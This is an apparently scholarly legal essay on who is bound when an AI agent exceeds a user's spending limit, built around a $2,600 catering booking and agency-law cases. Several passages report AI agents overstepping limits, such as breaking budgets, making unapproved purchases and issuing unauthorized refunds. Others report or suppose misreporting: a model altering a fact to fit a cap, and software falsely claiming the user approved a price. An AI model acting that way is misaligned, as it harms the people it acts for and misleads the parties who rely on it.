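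Much depends on what "unexpected" means, and their draft offers businesses three definitions to choose from. An action could count as unexpected because it falls outside the purposes or parameters in the parties' contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it from that kind of system, or because it departs from the parameters the user set.

A promise of $2,600 clearly departs from Maya's own parameters, but under the test of reasonable expectations it might be the kind of mistake people expect from a language model. The user-based definition would make attribution depend again on something close to actual authority, but the parties must agree on it beforehand. Two companies that trade every week can do that, but a person who needs a caterer for one party will not have such a contract, and the draft applies only to businesses.

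### What happens to the $2,000 limit

A human assistant with the same job and limit would have had no actual authority to promise $2,600. Maya would owe the caterer nothing on the contract unless the caterer could establish apparent authority.

Under plain attribution, the limit has no effect by itself, so Maya needs some other ground for escaping the contract. If she cancels before the caterer has spent anything, she would usually owe damages equal to its lost profit of $900. Mik similarly thinks that apparent authority may be redundant for AI agents, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable without that doctrine.

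There is a reasonable case for this result. The caterer couldn't see the limit, while Maya chose the software and decided how closely to supervise it. She could have required it to show her each email. A seller who had to ask for every customer's private instructions would struggle to do business by email.

The problem is that this argument applies to any amount. If the software had promised $26,000, attribution would work the same way. Attribution doesn't distinguish acts that follow the user's instructions from acts that break them, because nobody expects a hammer or a vending machine to have instructions in that sense. But an AI agent does have instructions, and Maya gave hers clear ones.

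European civil law may be more favorable to Maya. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, agrees that software has no legal personality but still applies the rules on agency to it. In her account, a user is bound only within the mandate given to the AI agent. If the software exceeds clear instructions, the other side can't enforce the deal unless apparent authority applies, and the user's recourse is against the provider. Rida also expects the European Union's digital identity wallets to help, since they could carry a certificate stating, for example, that the software may spend up to €100. Rida's approach comes close to treating the software as an agent while denying that it is one, which DeMott would probably dislike, but it has the advantage of still giving effect to Maya's limit.

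### What the law of mistake gives back

UETA and the UNCITRAL guide both leave machine errors to the ordinary law of mistake. In the United States, Stern and Greenwood apply § 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts to AI agents. When only one party is mistaken, § 153 lets that party out of the contract if the mistake concerns a basic assumption on which they made it and materially hurts them. They must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (grossly unfair).

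Maya may not have been mistaken about anything in the relevant sense, because she hadn't seen the caterer's terms and so had no belief about them. Stern and Greenwood find the mistake in the user's assumption that the software will follow its instructions. In their example, a customer needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, but the software books a trip to Paris, France. But courts usually give relief for wrong beliefs about existing facts, not for bad predictions. Maya's best reply is that when the software accepted the caterer's terms, she wrongly believed it was still working within her budget.

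AI agents are known to make errors, and Stern and Greenwood ask whether people accept that risk just by using them. A court could find that someone who turned off the approval step had accepted it. But treating use alone as acceptance would be harsh on people who used the software as its provider had advertised it.

Even if Maya gets that far, the caterer had no reason to suspect a mistake, and a normal price is not unconscionable. The result would be different at $26,000, since most caterers know what their work is worth. Stern and Greenwood similarly suggest that the French hotel in their example might have reason to know something had gone wrong if the software left a note saying that its guest was coming for the conference in Texas.

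The doctrine of mistake therefore restores the user's protection against errors that the other side ought to notice. Proskauer gives two examples. In one, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and the software orders 101 two-packs. A pet shop might well question an order that large, although a kennel could have placed it. In the other, the user sets a limit of $100 for running shoes and the software pays £250. The shop sees only a customer buying expensive shoes. A human assistant's lack of authority would matter in both cases, but mistake would probably help only the dog food buyer.

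### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

If the other side also uses software, a court has to decide who could have noticed the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded through a program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault cut off Quoine's trading program from outside price data, and the exchange was left with few orders. The exchange's software then closed the positions of two customers who had traded on credit. To do so, it bought ether for them from B2C2's program at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when the program lacked market data.

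Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other things, that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were mistaken. The judges rejected this argument four to one. Because the programs were deterministic, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades. He had not set the fallback price to exploit another trader's mistake, and B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the price so plainly abnormal that Quoine should have been able to reverse them.

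The majority's test worked because one person had written the program for B2C2 and chosen the price, but it suits AI agents poorly. Suppose the caterer also uses an AI agent, and Maya's software offers it $26,000 for a small lunch. The people who trained the caterer's model have never heard of either woman, so on the majority's approach there might be nobody whose knowledge could help Maya, however absurd the price. A court could still answer Lord Mance's question by considering what a sensible caterer would have thought on reading the exchange. American law may reach that result more easily, since "reason to know" of the mistake is enough under § 153.

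UNCITRAL considered a general rule on what users of automated systems intend or know. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the question to judges, partly because national rules on intention and knowledge vary widely.

### What Maya is taken to know

The same problem arises with facts the software learns on the user's behalf, such as the caterer's warning that she can't guarantee a nut-free kitchen. Some of the relevant rules apply whether or not the user knows of the warning. Under UETA § 15, an email counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". If the warning was one of the terms of the caterer's offer, an acceptance attributed to the user would normally include it, just as people are held to contracts they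 sign without reading.

Maya's knowledge matters when the warning was not a term of the contract. Suppose a guest with an allergy falls ill and Maya accuses the caterer of hiding the danger. The caterer would want to show that Maya knew, and receipt of an email doesn't quite prove that. If the software were legally an agent, the court could impute its knowledge to Maya. DeMott finds this shortcut in proof useful.

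Mik worries that if the machine's act is treated as the user's own, the user could also be treated as knowing everything the software processed or inferred, and perhaps what it could reasonably have inferred.

Her other objection, that a neural network's knowledge is difficult to extract, is strongest for what a model learned in training. Suppose its training data included a news story about the caterer failing a health inspection. It would be very hard to establish whether the model "knew" this when it made the booking, and Maya had no practical way to find out. The email about nuts, by contrast, is in her inbox and probably in the software's log, so nobody has to look inside the model to find it. She also gave the software access to that inbox and asked it to deal with the caterer. A court could fairly charge her with knowledge of what the caterer wrote, whether or not it relied on agency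 law, and still decline to charge her with knowledge of whatever else the model had picked up.

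## What the user authorised and when the software exceeds it

Under plain attribution, Maya's $2,000 limit gives her little protection against the caterer. It would protect her much more if a court applied agency law to her software, or followed Rida and held users only to the mandate they gave. The limit would also be central to any complaint Maya made to her provider. In each of these disputes, someone has to establish what she authorized.

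### Express and implied authority

Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants when the agent acts. The authority is express if the principal spelled out the act, and implied if the act follows from the task. Section 2.02 covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. If Maya sends a human assistant to hire a caterer, the assistant can ask about allergies, compare menus and give out the party's address, even though Maya mentioned none of this.

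How far implied authority goes depends on the circumstances. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. They suggest that a grocery order normally implies an instruction to buy at the best price, but that just after an outbreak of bird flu the buyer has to weigh a high price against not getting a staple at all.

The test in § 2.01 requires that the agent actually hold the belief and that the belief be reasonable. An assistant who knows that Maya would refuse a deal has no authority to make it, even if her words could cover it. Software may not have beliefs in the legal sense, and a judge deciding a dispute over a catering bill will not want to settle whether it does. The law firm FBT Gibbons thinks reasonableness is also hard to assess for software. Courts can judge a human agent's inference against trade practice and shared commercial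 context, but a program's inference may come from a ranking formula or a statistical model and can be hard to connect with anything the user communicated.

Courts have reason to be cautious about treating what a model writes about its own decision as its belief. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested sixteen models as shopping agents and had each one report whether the product information answered the shopper's known concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. In 60% of the cases where a model went ahead on weak information, it had reported that the information was missing or contradictory. If those reports were beliefs, the models often made purchases that contradicted them.

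### What could replace belief

A court could keep most of § 2.01 and replace the software's belief with something easier to prove, such as what a reasonable human assistant would have understood. The Restatement already comes close to this. Under § 2.02, the standard for an agent's interpretation is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instructions, unless the agent knows that the principal meant something else.

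On this test the $2,600 promise was unauthorized, because nobody told "at most $2,000" would think $2,600 was allowed. Good reasons for the choice would not change that. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank, which acts as its customer's agent when it makes payments, has a strict duty to keep to the customer's mandate, and that reasonable care matters only where the instructions leave it some latitude. By the same reasoning, a court could look at how carefully Maya's software chose among caterers within the $2,000 limit, but care could not excuse a promise above it.

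The test is harder to apply when the software has more information than an assistant would. Suppose the caterer quotes $1,950 plus a 20% service charge, for a total of $2,340, and years of Maya's email show that the budgets she states always exclude service charges. An assistant who started last week would not know this, but software with access to her mailbox could find it in seconds. If the court imagines an assistant who has read everything, the software's authority may grow with the amount of mail it can search, which few users would expect when they connect an account.

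Another candidate is the objective meaning of the user's words, as an outsider would read them. One practical advantage is that the software's log usually preserves the exact prompt, whereas people often disagree later about what they told a human assistant. This test gives the same answer on $2,600. But words alone can authorise too much. A caterer who serves only steak might fit Maya's prompt even if every guest is a vegetarian and the guest list in her inbox shows this.

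Permission settings are the easiest evidence to obtain but the worst substitute of the three. Maya's software had permission to send email, and no setting capped the price it could promise. If permission were the test, both a $2,600 promise and a $26,000 promise would be authorized. The reasonable-assistant test works best. The prompt, the settings and earlier conversations are all evidence of what such an assistant would have understood.

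### Unclear instructions

Maya's limit was clear, but many prompts are not. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an office manager who tells an AI agent to reorder "the usual printer toner". That toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The order is below the spending threshold and follows the substitution rule that someone configured, but the manager can still say that nobody agreed to a new vendor or an overnight premium.

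The classic English authority is the House of Lords decision in *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872). A merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar through agents in Mauritius and wrote that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents shipped about 400 tons, all they could get at his price, and he refused it. The Lords held that he had to accept it because his order was ambiguous and the agents had adopted their reading in good faith. The UK Supreme Court restated the principle in *Philipp*, saying that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of an instruction does not break its contract with the principal.

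This protects the agent, which matters little when the agent is software that nobody can sue. But it can also protect outsiders. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a 1921 case from Ceylon, the judges allowed both the agent and the person who dealt with the agent to hold the principal to an honest reading of ambiguous instructions. So if Maya's prompt had been ambiguous and her software had picked a reasonable reading, the caterer could rely on that reading, at least in a court that accepted the software as an agent.

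When a document setting out an agent's authority is ambiguous, the principal's silence can also count as consent. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a document could reasonably be read as letting agents make provisional contracts that would bind the principals unless they objected. On that reading, a jury could infer consent from the principals' failure to object within a reasonable time. A user who lets software book things "unless I say no" has made a similar arrangement, and ignoring its notifications may count as consent.

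An agent given an ambiguous instruction cannot always choose one reading and act on it. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a Court of Appeal case about a letter of credit (a bank's undertaking to pay a seller who presents the right documents), Lord Justice Robert Goff said that if an ambiguity is plain on the face of the document, it "may well be right" for the agent to ask the principal first, if time permits. He did not impose a fixed duty to ask, but he thought modern communications strengthened the case for asking. That argument is stronger now that software can send a question in a second, though the user's reply takes longer.

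Suppose Maya had typed, "Find a caterer for next Saturday, around $2,000, nothing too fancy." "Nothing too fancy" leaves the menu to the software, and she would have trouble disowning a reasonable choice. "Around $2,000" sets no exact limit. It probably covers $2,150, but $2,600 is 30% above the figure she gave, and a sensible assistant with a week to spare would have texted her first. Even this vaguer prompt may therefore not authorize the deal. Adding "don't bother me with details" would have widened the software's discretion over menus and delivery times, but would hardly have covered a 30% increase in price.

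The toner order raises a different problem, because the instruction looked clear until the product was out of stock. Robert Goff's remark concerned an ambiguity visible from the start, but an agent has just as much reason to ask when the doubt appears halfway through the task.

Shopping agents often misread approximate budgets. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 configurations of shopping agents on 291 tasks. When the request said "around" a certain amount, only 49% of the results fell within the intended range, often because the agents spent too little, apparently treating the figure as a ceiling. The principal in *Ireland v. Livingston* also complained of receiving too little. A user who wanted a $2,000 dinner and got a $1,200 one might have to accept it if a reasonable assistant could have read the figure as a cap.

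Scholz is more skeptical of vague instructions. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes her view that such instructions cannot show the objective intent that a contractual promise needs. It also reports an opposing argument by a commentator named Oliver that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer on whatever terms the program proposes. *Ireland v. Livingston* is a better guide to Maya's case than either view. Under that decision, a vague order still has legal effect, but it binds the person who gave it only to readings that a reasonable agent could adopt.

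### Access to an account is not authority

The token that lets Maya's software write to the caterer would also let it write to her landlord and give notice on her apartment. No one would think she had authorized that by connecting her mailbox. Shimizu and colleagues draw this distinction. They call technical permission to transact "credential authority" and study when a purchase is appropriate for software that already has it.

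A setting can still be evidence of authority, because a user who chooses it communicates something about what they want. FBT Gibbons discusses a system that records approval to spend up to $500 on office supplies. The record helps to show the user's wishes about price, but does not settle whether the software may change brands, sign up for a subscription bundle or use an unfamiliar merchant. A default that the user never saw is even weaker evidence. Authority can also extend beyond what the settings allow. If Maya tells her software to pay a $500 deposit but her card has a $300 cap, the software has authority for a payment that it cannot make.

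Desai and Riedl put more trust in technical limits. They argue that APIs, the interfaces through which programs request services from one another, can do much of the work of controlling an agent, and that this control is arguably stronger than the law's control over human agents. A hard limit works well against large payments. In a test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked for an immediate $1,200 refund although the relevant role allowed only $500. When the refund tool had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through.

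But in nine of the 60 trials on the limited platform, the software issued a partial refund that the customer had not agreed to accept, which was wrong even though it was within the technical limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents, describes a related problem in which payment rules check transactions one at a time, so each can pass while the total exceeds what the user intended. With a cap of $2,000 per payment, Maya's software could hire three caterers for the same party at $1,900 each.

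A payment cap also doesn't prevent a promise made by email. To prevent one, the provider needs a check that compares the draft with Maya's instructions, and that check has to interpret language too.

### How often AI agents go beyond their instructions

Gilbert + Tobin reports that AI agents shopping for a phone exceeded the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. The figure appears to come from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), whose results are less alarming for the better models. In the experiment, nine models bargained with one another, each as buyer and as seller, over 50 products across electronics, vehicles and real estate. Every buyer received five budgets in turn, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. The prompt included an instruction to accept a deal only if it was within budget, so the limit was express.

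Only Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, broke its budget in more than 10% of cases overall, at 11.76%. GPT-3.5 was at 6.25% in the results table, although the accompanying text puts it above 10%, and Qwen2.5-14B was at 4.78%. The other six models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, ranged from 0.36% to 2.98%. Gilbert + Tobin adds that the rate rose toward 20% with a mid-range budget. The nearest figure that Zhu and colleagues discuss is almost 18.5%, but that is how often Qwen2.5-7B, as the seller, agreed to a price below its own cost when the buyer's budget was lowest.

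Buyers went over budget only when the user's budget was below the retail price, which is Maya's situation.

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models rarely exceed a limit when the comparison is simple. Shimizu and colleagues set a price ceiling for each shopper and offered an otherwise suitable product at 20% above it, which on Maya's budget would be $2,400. The sixteen models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, went ahead in 0.4% of cases overall. Agents seem to exceed limits more often when the arithmetic is harder. In *ComboShoppingBench*, where agents assemble baskets and apply coupons, 15% of results did not comply with a stated cap.

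Neither figure applies directly to Maya's case. The shoppers' agents in Shimizu and colleagues' test saw one product, with the price and the limit labelled, and made one decision. Maya's software exchanged several emails with a person who wanted a higher price. Zhu and colleagues' experiment is closer to Maya's case, but it used much older models.

The larger problem in the newer tests is purchases below the limit. Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to put themselves in the shopper's place and say whether the software should refrain from buying, ask first or buy automatically. They collected judgments on 270 cases. When a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models made one anyway between 39% and 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so in 51% of these cases. Even when the product fit, the price was normal and the shopper could return it, people withheld permission for an automatic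 purchase in 37 of 63 judgments.

These percentages do not measure how often software acts without authority in the legal sense. The standard prompt told the models that the shopper had delegated the purchase, wanted them to complete it and did not want unnecessary interruptions. A human assistant with those instructions could reasonably believe that buying was allowed, and § 2.01 protects a reasonable belief even when the principal privately wanted something else. The fifteen people also disagreed a good deal with one another, so an assistant could not just have guessed their wishes.

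Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's answers into a short list of rules, such as asking first when an item was not returnable, and added the list to the prompt. Unapproved purchases fell for every model, to between 11% and 48%, with GPT-5.5 at 17%. A purchase that breaks one of those rules is much closer to an act without authority. But the list only summarised the person's preferences and could not settle every case.

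Without the rules, the models also sought confirmation in only 4% of cases, whereas people chose "confirm first" in about half. The prompt discouraged questions, which partly explains the gap. But a provider that ships software with such a standing instruction still makes it less likely to ask when *European Asian Bank* would favor asking.

### Withdrawing authority

A principal can generally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, although breaking that promise may mean paying damages. Under § 3.10 of the Restatement, revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Under § 2.01, authority depends on the agent's belief at the moment of acting, so an assistant who agrees to a caterer's terms at noon has authority for that deal even if Maya changes her mind at one.

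It is less clear when software has notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access-management system. The software checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000.

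The paper calls this deal unauthorized, but it might be authorized under agency law. A human buyer who had no reason to know of the change would still have had authority. But if the buyer's job included checking the current limit before signing, the new entry would probably have counted as notice. A sensible rule for software would be to treat notice as received when the user enters the change where the provider accepts instructions, even if the running task has not processed it. Otherwise, software would keep its authority longer if it was badly designed and slow to process changes.

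A user who sets a new limit in the middle of a conversation withdraws part of the software's authority, and models do not handle this reliably. *TurnFlow* (2026) gives two sample conversations about choosing a camera. In one, the model recommended an $899 camera, then switched to one at $679 when the user gave an absolute maximum of $750. In the other, a different model resolved the same conflict between an attractive camera and the cap by altering one of the facts it had received. Two conversations cannot establish a failure rate, but this error would be hard for the user to notice because the recommendation would appear to respect the limit.

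Withdrawals can also be unclear. In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), which the UK Supreme Court discusses in *Philipp*, a customer sent a telegram to stop a cheque. The telegram gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked. The House of Lords disagreed on the facts but did not doubt that a bank must take reasonable care with such an order. If Maya types "cancel the food thing" while her software is arranging both a caterer and a grocery delivery, it should stop both and ask which she means, because a short delay will usually harm her less than an unwanted contract.

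Disconnecting an account is a separate step from withdrawing the software's authority. If Maya cancels the Gmail token, the software can't send more email, but the caterer isn't told and may go on preparing for the party. If she only types "stop", the software loses its authority but can still send an acceptance until she cancels the token. *SoK* notes that payment systems have this weakness too, since spending rules stay in force until someone revokes them, and by then a harmful transaction may already have gone through.

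Once the software has accepted with authority, revocation does not undo the contract, but it may still help the user. Mrs Philipp had instructed Barclays to pay fraudsters, and the Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question her instructions. According to Travers Smith's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, however, the court let her continue with a claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money after the fraud came to light. Maya could make a similar argument against her provider if she cancelled within minutes but the software waited two days to tell the caterer, who had turned away other work in the meantime.

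If the software ignores her message and accepts the caterer's offer an hour later, it does so without actual authority. The caterer cannot tell this from an email signed "Maya", and may still be able to hold her to the deal through apparent authority.

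## When the user is bound despite the limit

Apparent authority protects third parties, who rarely hear what a principal has told an agent. Under § 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the third party's belief in the agent's authority must be reasonable and "traceable to the principal's manifestations", which can be words or conduct.

The belief that matters is therefore the third party's, not the agent's, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) points out. A court need not decide whether Maya's AI agent believes anything, because the caterer can testify about what she herself believed and why.

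Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under § 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission, so Maya does not end it by telling only her software to stop.

Estoppel, in § 2.05, makes people who made no such manifestation liable if they intentionally or carelessly caused the third party's belief, or if they knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have justifiably changed position to its detriment, which § 2.03 does not require. Suppose the caterer writes, "Thanks for confirming $2,600, I'll turn down my other booking," and Maya reads this and says nothing. She may be liable even if nothing she did earlier suggested that her software could agree to a price.

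In *The "Bunga Melati 5"*, Singapore's Court of Appeal said the difference between the two doctrines was "not, as it were, that apparent". The court discussed an English case in which Mr Lintern knew that a buyer wrongly thought Mrs Lintern could negotiate the sale of his property. His failure to correct the buyer amounted to a representation that she could.

### Limits the other side never heard about

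The Edison company hired singers to promote its phonograph at "tone test" recitals, where an artist sang a song and the machine then played a recording of it so the audience could compare them. Fuller, the general supervisor of the company's musical division, hired a singer named Kidd. His superior had told him that the company would pay singers only for the weeks in which record dealers booked them, but Kidd believed she would get $300 a week from October 15 to April 1, with or without bookings.

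Judge Learned Hand ruled for the singer in *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917). He measured Fuller's authority by the customary powers of people who hire singers for recitals, and found that a limit like this one was "unheard of in the circumstances". The Second Circuit upheld the jury's award of $6,885.45 in *Thomas A. Edison, Inc. v. Kidd* (1917). The court thought it highly improbable that a popular singer would commit herself to one company for almost six months with no promise of pay.

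Hand also doubted that estoppel explained such cases, since a principal who has never communicated with the third party can hardly have misled them. He argued instead on practical grounds that someone who picks another person to act with discretion has "vouched to some extent for his reliability", and that delegation would be pointless if outsiders had to confirm every term with the principal. The principal should therefore answer for the agent's "minor deviations", though perhaps not for a total departure from the job.

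Much of this applies to Maya. She used software to avoid dealing with caterers herself, and paying $600 too much for the right service looks more like a deviation than a departure. But Hand could rely on a custom that singers and their employers both knew. AI agents have no settled customary powers. Some only suggest times for meetings, while others buy things, and a caterer who reads "AI assistant" can't tell which kind it is.

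In *Lind v. Schenley Industries* (1960), the Third Circuit held a liquor distributor to a manager's promise about pay. A vice president had told Lind, an employee, to ask his superior, Kaufman, about his new duties and salary. Kaufman later promised Lind a commission of 1% of the gross sales of Lind's subordinates. The company argued that only its president could set salaries. The majority replied that this limit disproved actual authority but was irrelevant to apparent authority, because the company had made Kaufman its spokesman to Lind. The court reinstated a judgment of $36,953.10 for the commission.

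The trial judge had thought nobody could reasonably believe in a commission that would almost quadruple Lind's $150 weekly salary. The majority disagreed. Lind had worked on commission for years, a jury could have put his earlier earnings at about $18,000 a year, and there was evidence that some state managers received 1%. The majority distinguished *Gumpert v. Bon Ami*, where a director had offered a recruit $25,000 in cash and the same amount in stock. That offer might be unusual enough to put the recruit on notice that the director lacked authority. Judge Hastie, dissenting, would have allowed a new trial, partly because the commission would have made Lind better paid than any executive except the president.

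Maya's caterer is in a stronger position than Lind was, since nobody could call her price unusual.

### An agent's word about its own powers

English courts treat apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, as a form of estoppel. Lord Justice Diplock gave the usual conditions in *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company law case. Someone with actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the matter concerned, must have represented to the third party that the agent could make a contract of that kind. The representation must have induced the third party to enter into the contract. The company's constitution must not have prevented the company from making such a contract or delegating the power to make it.

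Maya can speak for herself and is free to hire caterers, so her dispute would depend on representation and inducement. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda and some other places, applied both conditions strictly in *East Asia Company v PT Satria* (2019). A director had agreed to sell his company's only asset. The buyer's representative had read the company's bye-laws, knew that only the board could approve the sale, and admitted that he went ahead because he trusted the director. The judges found that the company had made no representation about the director's power to sell, and that the buyer had in any case relied on the director's assurances. A caterer who testified that she relied only on the AI agent's assurance would have the same problem.

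The leading case on agents who vouch for their own authority is the House of Lords' *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986). Two Danish shipowners would buy a gas carrier from Mundogas only if Mundogas chartered it back for three years. Magelssen, Mundogas's vice president for transportation, had authority to agree to the sale but not to that charter, and the buyers knew he had no general authority to make it. A broker conspiring with Magelssen told them that Magelssen had obtained special permission. Magelssen signed the charter, and Mundogas learned of it only in 1982, when the freight market had fallen and Mundogas tried to return the ship.

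The Lords held that the charter did not bind Mundogas. Lord Keith explained that the buyers needed a representation from the company's responsible management, and that "no representation by Mr. Magelssen can help Armagas". It did not matter that the buyers would have found it hard to confirm his story. American law is the same on the main point. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

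This rule protects Maya if her software writes "I've checked with Maya and she's happy with $2,600" without having checked. If the caterer had known about the $2,000 limit, that sentence alone would not let the caterer hold Maya to the higher price.

In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), the Court of Appeal qualified the rule. The bank's agent had no power to grant a loan facility, but he wrote to the customer that head office had approved one. *An agent's apparent authority* (Magrath, 1993) reports that the judges held the bank to the offer because its agent had apparent authority to pass on head office's decisions. Lord Justice Steyn thought any other result would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and business customers negotiate. Lord Justice Evans, quoted in IndiaCorpLaw's *Ostensible Authority and Estoppel* (2012), said the power to communicate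 a decision need not be "commensurate with" the power to make it.

*First Energy* is hard to square with *Armagas*, and some lawyers doubted it, but the Privy Council later affirmed it unequivocally in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), as Pey Woan Lee notes in *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent* (2014). The cases can be reconciled if the principal has made the agent the normal channel for communicating the principal's decisions. Suppose Maya herself tells the caterer, "My AI assistant will let you know once I've approved the price." If the software then invents her approval, the caterer has a good argument under *First Energy*, because Maya said the answer would come from the software.

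### What counts as a sign from the user

Few users will write to a caterer about what their software is allowed to do, so a court would have to find Maya's manifestation in how she set up and used the software. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, posted in June 2026 that a consumer's setup and use of an AI agent might create apparent authority, but that the question is unsettled.

Connecting an account is the step most likely to bind the user despite the limit. The caterer never sees the permission screen that Maya clicked through, but she receives an email from Maya's address, which the software could send only because Maya gave it access. Giving that access resembles giving an employee the firm's letterhead. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1891, in a passage that Barnes (2021) quotes, that by employing an agent a principal leads the public to think the agent has "certain powers". An email from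 Maya's address shows at least that the software may write for her. It is less clear whether the email shows that the software may settle a price, since people let assistants handle their mail without letting them spend money.

Courts may be slow to find apparent authority when the principal is a private person. In *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*, a New Jersey case, a trampoline park wanted to enforce an arbitration agreement in a waiver that someone else had signed for a parent. On the limited record, the appeal court refused to hold that the park was entitled to rely on the signer's apparent authority. The ruling left open whether the park could prove its case later, but it suggests that a business can't just assume one private person may sign for another.

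Past deals are better evidence if the caterer knows about them. Lord Keith accepted that apparent authority can come from a course of dealing in which the principal has honored the agent's earlier contracts. If Maya's software had hired this caterer twice before, at $2,300 and $2,500, and Maya had paid both bills, the caterer could reasonably trust a third booking at $2,600. Payments to Maya's florist would not help the caterer. In *Armagas*, Magelssen had made two earlier charters beyond his usual powers with his employer's approval, but the buyers didn't know of them and so couldn't have relied on them.

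The provider's advertising is an even weaker basis for binding the user. A company may tell the public that its software "handles your bookings", but Maya didn't write that, and the company has no power to speak for her about her catering budget. A caterer's belief that the assistant has authority must be traceable to her own conduct. Advertising could still matter indirectly if, over time, it led most people to expect that an AI assistant with access to someone's email could hire a caterer. That expectation would be the kind of custom Hand relied on, and a user who let an assistant write to strangers would herself be creating that expectation in them.

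The caterer could also argue that Maya was careless. Section 2.05 already covers people who carelessly cause a false belief, and the South Dakota statute *Ostensible authority defined* extends ostensible authority itself to beliefs that a principal causes or allows "by want of ordinary care". A caterer there could argue that Maya should have kept the approval step on. Maya would reply that using a product as its provider advertised it is not careless.

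### Booking through "Maya's AI assistant"

In the open arrangement, the caterer gets an email signed "Maya's AI assistant" that accepts her price of $2,600. The signature is the software's own statement, so under *Armagas* it proves little by itself. The caterer's case depends on the sender's address, any earlier contact with Maya, and how ordinary the deal is.

If the message came from Maya's own address, the caterer probably has the better argument. Maya let the software correspond with sellers in her name and gave no sign that it wasn't allowed to close a deal. Hand also thought a principal should answer for this sort of deviation. A court that took a narrower view of email access could decide the other way, and no American appellate decision seems to settle the point.

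If the message came from an address at the provider and Maya had never written to the caterer, the caterer has much less evidence that she authorized it. Anyone can set up a program that signs itself "Maya's AI assistant". A name that software types into a public web form is weak evidence for the same reason.

Maya could avoid most of this by adding one line to the signature, such as "Bookings need Maya's confirmation." Lord Keith said that general apparent authority can never arise where the third party knows that the agent's authority excludes such a transaction. A caterer who read the line but took an unconfirmed booking therefore could not rely on general apparent authority. The caterer could still win if Maya habitually paid for unconfirmed bookings, because Maya's conduct would then contradict the signature.

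### When the caterer should check

The fact that people know AI agents make mistakes doesn't by itself make it unreasonable to rely on one without checking, though Maya might argue that it does. Human employees also make mistakes, and Kidd didn't have to call Fuller's superior. The caterer can't tell whether this email is an error just from knowing that AI agents sometimes make them. Shimizu and colleagues found that newer models rarely break a simple price limit, so a seller who assumed that an ordinary acceptance was within budget would usually be right.

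Maya also knows that AI agents make mistakes, and she can do more about them than the caterer can. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a deployer knows or should know that such harm can happen. They write mainly about organizations and negligence law, and a consumer has less reason to follow such reports. Still, Maya could have read her provider's warning, while the caterer had no control over the settings.

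Disclosing that an assistant is an AI does make one difference, because the caterer then knows there is somebody else to ask, and asking may take one text message. How much that matters depends on the legal test. In *Akai Holdings v Kasikornbank* (2010), Hong Kong's highest court let a third party rely on apparent authority unless its belief was dishonest or irrational, which included turning a blind eye. Several English judges followed that decision. The Privy Council disagreed with it in *PT Satria*, saying that a third party must make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made in the circumstances. The court below had found that the buyer would pass the *Akai* test but fail the stricter one, though the Privy Council didn't need the point to decide the case.

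Even the stricter test doesn't require a check on every deal. The buyer in *PT Satria* faced a sale of the company's only asset, for a price it might never receive, by directors who stood to recover more than $500,000. The buyer could easily have obtained the board's minutes. A $2,600 catering job is not unusual, but a price of $26,000 would be, and so would a demand that Maya pay in full months ahead with no refund. The caterer should also make inquiries if the software's emails conflict, for example if one gives a budget of $2,000 and the next accepts a price of $2,600.

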